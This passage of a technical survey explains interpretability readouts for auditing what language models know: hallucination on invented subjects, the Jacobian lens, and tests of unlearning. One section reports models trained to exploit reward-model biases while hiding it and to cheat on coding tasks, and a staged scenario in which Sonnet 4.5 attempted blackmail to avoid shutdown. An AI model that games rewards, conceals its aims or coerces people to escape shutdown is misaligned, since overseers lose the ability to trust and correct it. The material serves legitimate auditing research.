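To test this, Lu and colleagues needed subjects that no model could know, so they built a benchmark called SyntHal. They took 15 relations from the dataset of Hernandez and colleagues and wrote 200 questions for each about subjects with made-up names, such as the landmark Tedoso Hall, the company Dalete Systems and the star Bolo-03459. A search of Wikipedia and Wikidata found possible matches for only five of the 3,000 questions, all about superheroes such as Captain Lake. Some of the names are ordinary. One question asks for the father of Emily Brown, but it doesn't specify which Emily Brown, so the right response is still to refuse.

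They put the questions to four instruction-tuned models, each with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, and told them to answer with a single short phrase. Any specific answer, however hesitant, counted as a hallucination. Gemini 2.5 Flash, another language model, sorted the responses into hallucinations and refusals, and its labels matched the manual ones for all 200 responses checked by hand.

### The gain in cosine similarity

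Lu and colleagues measured the linearity of each relation on real facts. They didn't use Jacobians but fitted a map by ridge regression, which minimises

$$\sum_i \lVert o_i - (W s_i + b)\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$$

with $\lambda = 1$. Here $s_i$ is the average state over the subject's tokens in a middle layer, and $o_i$ is the average state over the answer's tokens in a late layer. The second term keeps $W$ small, which singles out one map even though there are too few facts for ordinary regression.

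They fitted the map on three quarters of the facts and tested it on the rest. The linearity score is the average gain in cosine similarity on these held-out pairs:

$$\Delta\cos = \text{mean}_j \big[\cos(W s_j + b,\; o_j) - \cos(s_j,\; o_j)\big]$$

Suppose states have two dimensions, France is $(3, 4)$, Spain is $(4, 3)$, and the held-out subject, the Eiffel Tower, is $(4, -3)$. Before mapping, the Eiffel Tower's cosine similarity with France is $(12 - 12)/25 = 0$. If the fitted map is $\tfrac12 s + (2,\ 4.5)$, it takes the Eiffel Tower to $(4, 3)$, which has a cosine similarity of $(12 + 12)/25 = 0.96$ with France. The gain for this pair is 0.96.

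However, $(4, 3)$ is Spain. The score is high because the map's output is in the region that contains countries, even though the output is the wrong country. The map would also send an invented landmark at $(3, -4)$ to this region, at $(3.5,\ 2.5)$. Spain scores 21.5 there and France scores 20.5, so the readout would place the nonexistent landmark in Spain with high confidence.

The published examples suggest that the real score behaves much the same way. It is 0.94 for a landmark's country and still 0.62 for a company's CEO, although Jacobian maps almost never produce the right CEO. The maps do distinguish somewhat between subjects. In a related test with facts the models knew, regression maps gave the same first token as the model 53 to 56% of the time, compared with 20% for always giving the most common first token.

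### More linear relations, more invented answers

In all four models, and in two larger ones from Mistral, hallucinations were more common for more linear relations:

| Model | Average hallucination rate | Correlation with linearity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.5% | 0.583 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.1% | 0.599 |
| Gemma-7B | 63.5% | 0.658 |
| Mistral-7B | 48.0% | 0.836 |
| Mistral Small (24B) | 64.1% | 0.897 |
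| Mistral Large (123B) | 67.9% | 0.584 |

Each correlation rests on 15 points, one per relation. In the four smaller models, the correlation stayed above 0.5 when any single relation was omitted. An earlier version of the study by Lu, Liu and Schütze (2026) had only six relations and found correlations of 0.78 to 0.82. With six points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the larger set is a clear improvement, even though most of the correlations are now lower. The two larger models don't show a consistent effect of size.

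The models made things up much more often when they were instructed to answer in a short phrase. Without that instruction, the average rate fell to between 27 and 38% in Gemma, Mistral-7B and Qwen, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.80, and to almost zero in Llama. When the prompt told the models to say "I don't know" if they didn't know, the rate was at most 4% in all four, which left too few hallucinations for a meaningful correlation. So the models can still withhold an answer even if linear structure makes it easy to produce. Even a very small model can do this. MiniCPM5-1B has the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, a collection of benchmark results for current models.

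### Tedoso Hall and Dalete Systems

One model placed Tedoso Hall in the United States, and one named Golan Vekstein as the CEO of Dalete Systems. Both answers are hallucinations, but guesses like the first are more likely to mislead an auditor. Many real landmarks are in the United States, so a model that guesses it will often be right and seem to know the answer. An invented personal name will almost never match the real CEO's, so a correct full name is much better evidence of knowledge than a correct country.

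Lu and colleagues also examined 13,960 answers about real subjects that disagreed with the dataset. A language model with web search judged whether each was at least a plausible answer of the right type, such as "France" when the question asks for a country. About 81% were, and the share was higher for more linear relations, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.82. For example, one model said Nike developed the iISO flash shoe (a camera fitting), presumably because of the word "shoe".

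Part of this correlation follows from the definition of "plausible". When a model named Salomon Menuhin as the father of the violinist Yehudi Menuhin, the answer counted as implausible because no publicly known person has that name, even though it looks like a name his father could have had. Wrong guesses about fathers often name nobody, unlike wrong guesses about countries, which are nearly always real countries. Some of the "wrong" answers may also be right, since a company can have changed its CEO after the dataset was compiled.

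When the models did answer, they were also right more often for more linear relations. A readout therefore works best for relations where models recall more facts and produce more convincing guesses.

### Other explanations

The number of possible answers may explain much of the correlation, since having only a few makes both guessing and fitting a linear map easier. Lu and colleagues controlled for this with six measures of how varied the answers are in the dataset. Linearity remained a significant predictor of hallucination with five of them. It was not significant ($p = 0.09$) with the sixth, the effective number of answers, which gives rare answers less weight. That measure and the differences between models explained 61% of the variance, and adding linearity raised this to 65%.

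The matrix may not be essential either. When Lu and colleagues replaced the affine map with a single offset vector for each relation, the correlations were about as high, from 0.57 to 0.81. This suggests that the correlations depend on how easily the model can get from a subject to the right type of answer, not on how well a matrix distinguishes one subject from another.

Models may also refuse because they don't recognise a name. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) used sparse autoencoders to find directions in Gemma 2 that respond to known or unknown names across players, films, songs and cities. One direction for unknown names responds to "Michael Joordan" but not to "Michael Jordan". Adding it to the internal state made the 2-billion-parameter chat model refuse almost every question and weakened the attention heads that normally carry facts from the name to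 the end of the prompt. Adding the direction for known names made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist.

This evidence is causal, while Lu and colleagues found only a correlation across relations. But name recognition alone wouldn't explain differences between questions about the same type of subject, such as who a person's father is and what sport they play, so both mechanisms may contribute.

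Lu and colleagues never applied their fitted maps to the states of the invented subjects. We therefore don't know whether the map for countries would return "United States" for Tedoso Hall, as the model did. If it returned a different country, the model's answer would probably have another source. They also didn't test whether changing a model's internal states would make it refuse more or less often, which they acknowledge would be necessary to establish a cause.

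### Control subjects for an audit

The study suggests that auditors can read out a sensible object, even the correct one, when the model has not learned the fact. In one test by Rohweder and colleagues, a map's constant term alone gave the right playing position for 7 of 24 athletes.

Names also contain clues, as when a Korean-sounding name suggests South Korean citizenship. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) collected more than 8,000 prompts about invented subjects for which GPT-2 XL consistently ranked an answer of the right type among its top three. They also examined 1,209 facts that earlier studies of recall had used and that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. For 510 of them, the model probably relied on a shortcut such as a clue in the name.

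An auditor can estimate how much of a readout's success comes from clues like these by giving every real subject an invented twin with a similar name. There is no correct answer for the twin, but the auditor can check whether the readout returns the *real* subject's answer for it. If $R$ is the readout, $a_i$ the true answer, and $s_i$ and $s_i'$ the states for the real subject and its twin, the part that depends on the real subject is

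$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big(\mathbf{1}[R(s_i) = a_i] - \mathbf{1}[R(s_i') = a_i]\Big)$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Suppose a readout gives the right country for 70 of 100 landmarks, and gives the same country for 45 of their twins. Then only 25 percentage points of its 70% accuracy are evidence that the model knows something about the particular landmarks.

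Each invented twin needs to share the parts of the real name that could mislead the readout. The entity lens of Rohweder and colleagues, for example, returned words for the actor Barry Sobel that fit the rabbi Henry Sobel. A twin with an invented first name and the surname Sobel would probably reveal this mistake, but one with a different surname wouldn't.

The random-label control that Hewitt and Liang introduced in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) would not expose a probe that only recognises Korean names. Such a probe would fail on random labels and do well on real ones without any knowledge of the people. *Excess Separability* (2026), which is about detecting whether a model has trained on benchmark questions, therefore also requires a comparison with the best classifier that uses only surface features. For landmarks, this could be a classifier that predicts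 the country from the spelling of the name.

A similar check is useful for methods that use a second model to describe the first model's internal state in words. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that for some tasks, the second model could have got everything in such descriptions from the input text alone.

Invented names are rare strings, and *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), a study of a Polish language model, warns that rare tokens by themselves can disturb the model's internal states. A readout might then fail on the twins because their states are unusual, which would make its success on real subjects look more impressive than it is. That study therefore also used real subjects that the model didn't know. For controls, Ye and colleagues used events from after their model's training, and Ferrando and colleagues used 283 song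 titles from after theirs.

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) tests a readout that picks the option in a multiple-choice question that the model seems to recognise as correct. When eight models were told to hide what they knew, the readout found the right answer 70 to 87% of the time. On the baseline questions, which the models couldn't answer reliably, it was right 28 to 40% of the time, though chance is 25%. Some of these questions may have been partly known, because a question counted as known only if the model answered it correctly in every order of the options. After one unlearning method, the readout's accuracy on the targeted questions fell from 85% to 39%, close to that test's baseline of 35%. Dingeto notes that the readout can't distinguish knowledge that training has erased from knowledge the model never had.

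Even a well-matched twin can't rule out that the model inferred the answer from other facts about the real subject. If a model has learned that someone played for the Chicago Bulls, a readout may return "basketball" even though no training text named the person's sport. A comparison with a retain-only model, which is trained on the same data except for the fact in question, would settle this. If the readout recovers the fact from the retain-only model just as often, its success on the original model isn't evidence that the original learned the fact from the removed data.

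## The Jacobian lens in Claude Sonnet 4.5

An auditor can use an affine relation map only to test for facts they already suspect. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which does not require the auditor to choose a relation first. For any internal state, the lens lists the words that the state makes the model more likely to use, immediately or later in the text. Researchers at Anthropic developed the lens and tested it mainly on the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

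### One matrix per layer

Let $h_{\ell,i}$ be the residual stream at position $i$ after layer $\ell$. A small change to this vector changes the final state at $i$ and, because attention heads copy information forward, at later positions $j$ too. In any single text, the Jacobian depends on what the model happens to be using the state for. Gurnee and colleagues therefore averaged it over positions and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, similar to the texts that models learn from in pretraining:

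$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,i,\;j \ge i,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,j}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,i}}\right]$$

This gives one matrix per layer, which then serves for every prompt. To decode a state, they multiply it by the matrix and apply the model's usual last steps, normalisation and the unembedding $W_U$:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

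The matrix stands in for all the layers after $\ell$. If we replace it with the identity matrix, we get the logit lens. An affine relation map also uses averaged Jacobians, but from a few prompts about one relation:

| | Logit lens | Affine relation map | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of token $t$, without normalisation | $u_t \cdot h$ | $u_t \cdot (\beta W s + b)$ | $u_t \cdot J_\ell h$ |
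| Texts behind the matrix | none | eight prompts about one relation | 1,000 general texts |
| Effect measured at | – | the end of the prompt | the same and all later positions |
| Constant term | no | yes | no |

In OLMo-3-7B, the capitals map favoured capitals over other cities in large part because of its constant. The Jacobian lens has no comparable term, so an auditor can't make it favour capitals. It might list "Warsaw" for a text about Poland, but the list wouldn't show whether Warsaw is there as the capital or as the largest city. Gurnee and colleagues make the same point about "spider", "legs" and "eight", which can appear together without any sign of how they are related. The auditor has to infer the fact triple from the listed words.

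The Jacobian lens clearly improves on the logit lens in the middle layers. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, compares the two in Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers, on the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" appeared at layer 29. With the Jacobian lens, "Spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first in layers 22 to 24.

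That is only one prompt, but Gurnee and colleagues ran a larger comparison in Sonnet 4.5. They used six sets of prompts that require the model to work out a known word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The Jacobian lens recovered these words more often than the logit lens on all six sets, though only slightly more often on two-step factual questions. The tuned lens did worst. It is trained to predict the model's output, so it tends to skip the intermediate steps. On a prompt that leads to "red" by way of Mars, the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the network. The Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token through most of the network, but this matters little to an auditor who can see the model's output.

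### Exchanging an unspoken step

Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". It has to combine two facts, and the word that links them, "spider", appears only in the lens. To test whether the model uses this intermediate result, Gurnee and colleagues replaced "spider" with "ant" inside the model.

In layer $\ell$, every token has a direction $v_t = J_\ell^\top u_t$, along which its score in the lens rises fastest. The directions of related words overlap, so a dot product isn't enough to measure how much of each a state contains. Suppose $v_{\text{spider}} = (1, 0, 0)$, $v_{\text{ant}} = (1, 1, 0)$ and $h = (3, 0, 5)$. The dot product of $h$ and $v_{\text{ant}}$ is 3, although we can build the state without any "ant":

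$$h = 3\,v_{\text{spider}} + 0\,v_{\text{ant}} + (0, 0, 5)$$

Exchanging the two coefficients gives

$$h' = 0\,v_{\text{spider}} + 3\,v_{\text{ant}} + (0, 0, 5) = (3, 3, 5)$$

The remainder, $(0, 0, 5)$, does not change. Gurnee and colleagues found the coefficients by least squares, made the exchange at every position in the prompt, and then ran the rest of the model. The answer changed from "8" to "6".

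They repeated this with 50 two-step factual prompts, choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The answer matching the replacement became the model's top prediction in 70% of cases in both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and in 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. All 50 intermediate words were single tokens, which suits the lens.

Two results make it unlikely that the exchange just inserts the answer, as it would if the direction for "ant" contained a little of "6". Exchanging the intermediate words took effect about 17% earlier in the network than exchanging the answers. The researchers also gave Sonnet 4.5 the sum $(4 + 17) \times 2 + 7$, for which the lens lists 21, 42 and 49 in that order. Replacing 21 with 63 made 133 the top answer, and replacing 42 with 63 made it 70. The inserted number was the same both times, so the difference must come from the calculation the model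 still had to do.

A further experiment tested how much of the model's representation the lens captures. For each intermediate word in 90 two-step prompts, Gurnee and colleagues built a probe without using the lens. It was the average state over other prompts that imply the same word, minus the average over all the words. They split the probe into a part made up of at most 25 lens directions, which typically explained 10 to 15% of its variance, and a remainder. Then they exchanged each part separately:

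| What they exchanged | Answer changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| The two words' lens directions | 60% |
| The part of the probe made of lens directions | 61% |
| The remainder of the probe | 28% |
| The remainder, with the lens coordinates held at their original values | 6% |

The small part therefore has most of the effect on the answer, and the large remainder affects it mainly by changing the lens coordinates in later layers. An ordinary probe would use both parts without separating them.

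### One country, four questions

In an experiment closer to the recall of a single fact, Gurnee and colleagues used prompts asking for the capital, language, continent and currency of France, and made the same edit each time, replacing "France" with "China". According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, the answers became "Beijing", "Chinese", "Asia" and "Yuan". A direction that only contained "Beijing" couldn't have produced all four. As with the capital-city vector in GPT-2 Medium, the researchers inserted only part of a fact and the model had to supply the rest. The same edit worked for all four relations, whereas Hernandez and colleagues had to compute their edits to GPT-J from a different matrix for each relation.

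The full test gave less consistent results. It used four questions for each of four categories (countries, months, animals and number words) and twelve exchanges per question, for a total of 192. The right new answer ranked first in 76 cases (40%), and in 101 (53%) when the researchers doubled the strength of the exchange. At normal strength, the exchange succeeded in 42 of 48 cases for countries and in none of 48 for number words. When an exchange failed, the model usually kept its original answer.

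Failures were most common when the original word's direction was weakly present before the intervention. For number words, Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may handle small numbers outside the lens directions, or that it may use a direction for the number five that differs from the direction for the token "five". Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

It's also unclear how much simple recall depends on these directions. Anthropic says the model recalls simple facts without them, and Sonnet 4.5 kept its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, when the researchers removed the ten strongest lens directions at every position across a wide band of layers. But on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself, its score fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5. The country exchanges also changed the answers to one-step questions. Choosing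 among given options may require less of the model than naming the answer, so an auditor who wants to see a fact in the lens should probably ask an open question.

### Two models trained to misbehave

Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to two models that other researchers had trained to misbehave. One had learned that the systems scoring its answers in training have biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. It exploits these biases and hides that it does. It is a useful test for auditors because its hidden behavior is known, whereas they rarely know for certain what a model is hiding.

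At the start of the misbehaving model's responses, "reward" and "bias" regularly appeared among the lens's top 25 words, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?". This alone would be weak evidence, because whatever a model's states have in common adds the same scores each time, even though the lens has no constant term. Most of the other top words were generic ones such as "ai", "chat" and "assistant", and "reward" might have been another. But neither word appeared on any prompt in a comparison model trained without the hidden objective, which supports the interpretation that the words reflect that objective. Neither word appeared with the logit lens, even in the misbehaving model.

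The other model had learned to cheat on programming tasks. Its developers first trained it on synthetic documents describing specific ways to cheat, then with reinforcement learning on coding tasks, and finally with safety training that only partly corrected its behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues compared the model after each stage with a baseline that had gone through none of them. They gave each version 40 ordinary coding requests, made it begin its response with "I", and counted how often words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" appeared in the lens's top ten. The count was essentially zero for the baseline and high for the other three versions, peaking after reinforcement learning and falling after safety training.

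The words were already common after the model had trained on the documents, before it had received any reward for cheating, so they may partly reflect the documents' subject matter. Gurnee and colleagues interpret the words as a sign of deceptive intent but report no experiment in which removing them changed the code.

One experiment tested Sonnet 4.5 in a staged scenario where the model could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The lens listed "fake" and "fictional" at positions early in the prompt. Removing the directions for these and similar words reduced the share of responses that called the situation a test from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. This is much stronger evidence than the lens output alone that these directions affected the model's behaviour.

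The researchers knew how both models had been trained to misbehave, so they could choose which words to count. An auditor without that knowledge could look for any word that is more common than in an unmodified version of the model, if one is available. Shone and Dunlap (2026) took a similar approach with single neurons in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with its counterpart in the base model, and used the Jacobian lens to help interpret what the neurons write. This helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

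### What an empty readout can mean

If an auditor applies the lens and "Warsaw" doesn't appear, the simplest explanation is that the model isn't using the fact on this prompt. The lens decodes a state, which holds only a small part of what the model has stored in its weights. When Sonnet 4.5 read a long list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had already read were among the lens's top 25 in any middle or late layer. Since even words from the prompt can be missing, the absence of a fact that nobody asked about is very weak evidence that the model doesn't know it.

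A model can also use information that never appears in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 continue texts with fixed-width lines. The model broke its own lines at about the right column, which requires some record of their length, but the lens showed essentially no numbers. When they asked how long a line was, numbers appeared in the lens at twenty positions in one text, and the model answered "46". Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed this answer to "65" but had no effect on where the model broke lines.

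So an auditor is more likely to find a fact by asking about it, but the question shouldn't contain the answer. In experiments where the model copied an unrelated sentence, mentioning a concept in the prompt was enough to make it appear in the lens's output on most trials.

Many names are also too long for the Jacobian lens, which has one direction per token. It shows "blackmail" only as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot". This affects many of the facts an auditor might look for, such as the name of a company's CEO. Gurnee and colleagues built an alternative, the template lens, which has a template for each of about 12,700 words, made by averaging the model's states just before that word. When they replaced the template for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven, the model changed its answer about the nationality of *Swan Lake*'s composer from "Russian" to "German". Replacing the direction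 for the first token of one name with that of the other did not produce this change. But the template lens's vocabulary must be chosen in advance, so it loses part of the Jacobian lens's advantage over a relation map.

In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens produces mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these layers contain nothing the model could put into words or whether the averaged Jacobian fails to decode it. Experiments on other models suggest that this decoding failure is at least part of the reason. In GPT-J, Hernandez and colleagues could read most capitals from layer 3 of 28. The entity lens, which averages over entities of one type instead of general texts, might do better in early layers, but Rohweder and colleagues reported results for a later layer.

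Even in the middle layers, the lens misses most of what a state contains. The roughly 25 directions typically active at once explain at most 10% of a state's variance beyond what random directions would. Gurnee and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to split states into features, and at most about 15% of the features aligned with the lens. Many of the others track grammar or formatting, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation, but nobody has shown that the rest contain no facts.

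Some misses are due to how the average is computed. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions in the texts contribute very noisy Jacobians. Their J++ lens sorts each layer's states into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster and combines these using learned weights that mostly discard the bad clusters. In tests they describe as preliminary, it recovered intermediate words more reliably than the original lens. An auditor who finds nothing with one version should therefore try the other.

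A second kind of readout doesn't always settle the matter. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an internal state in words and another to reconstruct the state from the description. The descriptions can name people and relationships that don't fit into one token, but the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly require the descriptions to be true.

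Gurnee and colleagues compared the Jacobian lens with the autoencoder on a conversation in which a user wrote in English about drinking vodka at night and Claude Opus 4.6 replied in Russian. The autoencoder's output indicated that the model represented the user as Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. An AI agent using the lens found no words related to Russia at those positions and concluded that this was false. The benchmark counted the agent's conclusion as an error only because it treated the autoencoder's findings as correct. Either method could be wrong here, and the agent saw only one layer of the lens.

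Anthropic used these autoencoders when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) called it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal states directly. Lindsey, who supervised the work on the Jacobian lens, is concerned that models will do more of their thinking without writing it out. Claude Mythos 5.2 is already much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way.

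Gurnee and colleagues recommend the lens for flagging conversations to review. A monitor used this way can help even if it misses many cases, but an auditor who has to certify that a model no longer holds a fact can't accept so many misses.

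## Checking unlearning by patching, weight traces and nonlinear probes

If the Jacobian lens shows no sign of a fact, the model may have lost the fact or the lens may have failed to decode it. Other tests for leftover knowledge don't depend on translating an internal state into words. An auditor can pass the state to a second model and see whether that model can produce the answer, or check whether unlearning changed the weights that store the knowledge. Nonlinear probes can find information that no linear readout can recover.

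### Two rounds of patching

*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) compares three versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The full model has learned TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. The retain-only model has learned all but 400 of the questions. The unlearned model is the full model after unlearning those 400.

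In the first round, they give the full model and the retain-only model a question together with its correct answer. At the positions where the full model predicts the words of the answer, they replace its state after layer $\ell$ with the retain-only model's state and let the remaining layers run. Then they measure how much the average log-probability of the answer's $T$ tokens falls:

$$\Delta_\ell^{\text{ret}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\log p_{\text{full}}(y_t) - \log p_{\text{patched}}(y_t)\big)$$

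A large drop means that the full model's state at this layer contained something about the answer that the retain-only model's state lacks. Layers with a drop of 0.05 or less don't count. The second round repeats the procedure with states from the unlearned model, which gives $\Delta_\ell^{\text{unl}}$. The depth score is a weighted average of the ratio between the two drops:

$$\text{depth} = \frac{\sum_\ell \Delta_\ell^{\text{ret}} \cdot \text{clip}\big(\Delta_\ell^{\text{unl}} / \Delta_\ell^{\text{ret}},\, 0,\, 1\big)}{\sum_\ell \Delta_\ell^{\text{ret}}}$$

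Here "clip" sets ratios below 0 to 0 and ratios above 1 to 1. A score of 0 means that the full model recalls the fact as well with the unlearned model's states patched in as it does with its own. A score of 1 means that patching in those states reduces recall as much as patching in states from a model that never learned the fact.

One of the 400 answers says that an author writes historical fiction. Lee and colleagues tested it on a model that had learned to prefer "I don't know" to the true answers. These are some of the layers, counted from 0:

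| Layer | Drop, retain-only states | Drop, unlearned states | Ratio | Same ratio with the logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.053 | −0.059 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.346 | 0.039 | 0.113 | 1 |
| 11 | 0.838 | 0.088 | 0.105 | 1 |
| 13 | 1.299 | 0.299 | 0.230 | 1 |
| 15 | 1.713 | 0.436 | 0.254 | 0.254 |

For these five layers, the weighted average is $0.862 / 4.249 = 0.20$, and the published score over all layers is 0.209. By this measure, most of the knowledge remains in the model. The logit lens gives 0.801, which suggests that most of it is gone. Lee and colleagues attribute the gap to a shift in the unlearned model's states, which the unembedding can't decode but the full model's remaining layers can still process. The two methods give the same result at layer 15 because no layers remain after it.

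The lens readings contained a warning sign that the clipping hides. At layer 13, "historical fiction" scored lower in the unlearned model than in the retain-only model, with a drop of 2.465 compared with 0.926. A model that has merely forgotten an author shouldn't score lower than one that was never trained on text about the author. An auditor should look at the unclipped ratios too.

### How well the depth score works

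To test the score, Lee and colleagues trained 30 models on data with the 400 questions and 30 on data without them. Given one random model from each group, the depth score ranks the two correctly 97.1% of the time. The logit lens reaches 92.7%, and the best measure based on outputs alone, which compares the probabilities of right and wrong answers, reaches 94.7%. Patching therefore improves only slightly on outputs alone in this test. The depth score has a clearer advantage in stability, since it changes little when someone compresses the model's weights to 4 bits or briefly retrains the model on the forgotten items.

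The score also seems to roughly match the fraction of questions a model has never seen. A model that had never seen 10% of the 400 questions scored 0.153, and one that had never seen half of them scored 0.496.

A depth score of 0.77 best separated the two groups of 30. Lee and colleagues also produced 150 unlearned models with eight methods and picked the best model for each method without using the depth score. Only two of these eight models scored above 0.77. One of them, produced with UNDIAL, did very badly on output-based tests that compare it with the retain-only model, so a high depth score doesn't guarantee that unlearning worked as intended.

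Averages can hide large differences between facts. One model that had learned to answer "I don't know" scored 0.076 overall, but 0.624 on the 21 yes-or-no questions and 0.025 on people's names. Lee and colleagues suggest that "I don't know" works as a kind of negation of "yes" and so changes deeper layers, but is unrelated to a name like Hsiao Yun-Hwa. Their explanation is only a guess with so few yes-or-no questions, but an auditor who cares about names shouldn't rely on an average.

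Developers of large models rarely have a retain-only model. Without one, an auditor can run the second round alone and average the drops. This ranked the 150 models in almost the same order as the full score (rank correlation 0.994). But this average has no fixed endpoint, so the auditor can use it to compare how much models have forgotten but can't tell whether any of them has forgotten enough.

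### Which model supplies the answer?

A low score is harder to interpret in these tests because the model receiving the patch is the full model, which already encodes the fact. The patch replaces only the states at the positions that predict the answer. The states at the author's name, earlier in the text, are still the full model's own, so attention heads in later layers can retrieve the genre from them again.

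The first round corrects for much of this, because the retain-only model's states get the same help. But the unlearned model may, for example, still recognise the author, which the retain-only model can't. The unlearned model's states would then disturb the full model less, even if they no longer contained the genre, and a low depth score would be a false alarm about the fact itself.

*TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026) patched in the opposite direction, inserting the state at the last position of a full model into the same layer of a retain-only model. Both models were based on Llama-3.1-8B. On its own, the retain-only model predicted 61% of the answer tokens correctly, presumably because much of an answer's wording follows from the question and the preceding words. With the inserted states, it predicted 100% correctly. Since the retain-only model never learned these facts, the missing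 information must have come from the inserted states.

The 100% is not very impressive, because a state inserted after the last layer passes through only the final normalisation and the unembedding. The more useful result is that the layer at which the transfer starts to work, and keeps working at every later layer, varied widely between answer tokens. An auditor who inspects a single layer will therefore find some facts and miss others.

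Kim and colleagues used this experiment to decide where to unlearn, and inserted states from the original model. An auditor would have to insert states from the unlearned model instead. The test would be less prone to false alarms than the depth score. It would also be more prone to misses, because the retain-only model's layers might not be able to process states that unlearning has shifted.

### Traces in the weights

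Patching tests the states that a particular prompt produces. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, examined the weights directly, which doesn't require a prompt. The output of an MLP layer is a sum of fixed vectors:

$$o = \sum_j m_j\, v_j$$

The vectors $v_j$ come from the layer's second matrix and are the same for every prompt. The coefficients $m_j$ depend on the prompt and determine how much of each vector the layer adds to the residual stream. Unlearning can therefore suppress a vector by lowering its coefficient, without changing the vector. Lee and colleagues report that *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) found, by restoring parts of the original model, that unlearning had changed coefficients in the last layers but not the vectors.

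To find vectors that each belong to a single concept, Hong and colleagues applied the unembedding to each vector and looked at the 200 tokens with the highest scores. For one vector, these included "Harry", "Hog", "Row", "Herm" and "wand", which clearly relate to Harry Potter. Llama-2-7b-chat and OLMo-7B each have 352,256 candidate vectors, so the researchers discarded 30% with a simple statistic, had GPT-4 rate how clearly the remaining vectors' top tokens expressed a concept, and chose from the top-rated vectors by hand.

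They then tested whether each vector affects the model's answers about its concept by adding random noise to the vector and asking the model about that concept and five others. A vector passed if the answers about its own concept changed substantially and the other answers stayed similar. Of the 375 candidates, 285 passed.

Auditors find these vectors by using the unembedding to decode them into words, so they miss any vector that it can't decode. Once they have a vector, they can compare it before and after unlearning without decoding it.

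Methods that unlearn by ordinary fine-tuning hardly changed the vectors. The cosine similarity between old and new versions was 0.999. Hong and colleagues also compared the two lists of top tokens by Jaccard similarity, the number of shared tokens divided by the number of distinct tokens in both lists together. If two lists of 200 share $k$ tokens, this is

$$J = \frac{k}{400 - k}$$

For these methods, it was 0.98 to 0.99 in Llama, so 198 or 199 of the 200 tokens stayed the same. In OLMo it was 0.96 to 0.97, or about 196 or 197 tokens. But the models' answers about the concepts had changed almost completely. Their BLEU score, which measures overlap in wording with the original answers and is 1 for identical texts, was at most 0.25.

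This is good evidence that the methods don't erase the vectors, but weaker evidence that the knowledge is still usable. Fine-tuning tends to change individual weights very little, whatever the training data, and many small changes across a model can add up. There is also no retain-only model, meaning a Llama trained without the Harry Potter books, to compare these weights with.

Hong and colleagues also destroyed the vectors directly, one concept at a time. The BLEU score for questions about the concept fell to 0.53 in Llama and 0.33 in OLMo, while for other concepts it stayed at 0.95 and 0.79. Destroying one vector out of hundreds of thousands has a large effect, but the answers still overlap considerably with the original ones, so other weights must hold part of the knowledge. Hong and colleagues treat a change in the vector as necessary but not sufficient for erasing a concept, so an auditor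 can take an intact vector as a warning but needs more evidence than a damaged vector to conclude that the concept was removed.

The method also works at the level of concepts, so an auditor can't tell from an intact Harry Potter vector whether the model still holds a particular fact triple, such as (Harry Potter, creator, J. K. Rowling). A private person who appears in a few documents is unlikely to have their own vector, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge that models may store rare knowledge in less obvious ways.

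### Information that both models share

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, define leftover knowledge as a quantity in bits. Let $Y$ be 1 if a question belongs to the set the model should forget and 0 otherwise. $B$ is the original model's state for the question and $U$ is the unlearned model's. The information that $B$ provides about $Y$ has two parts:

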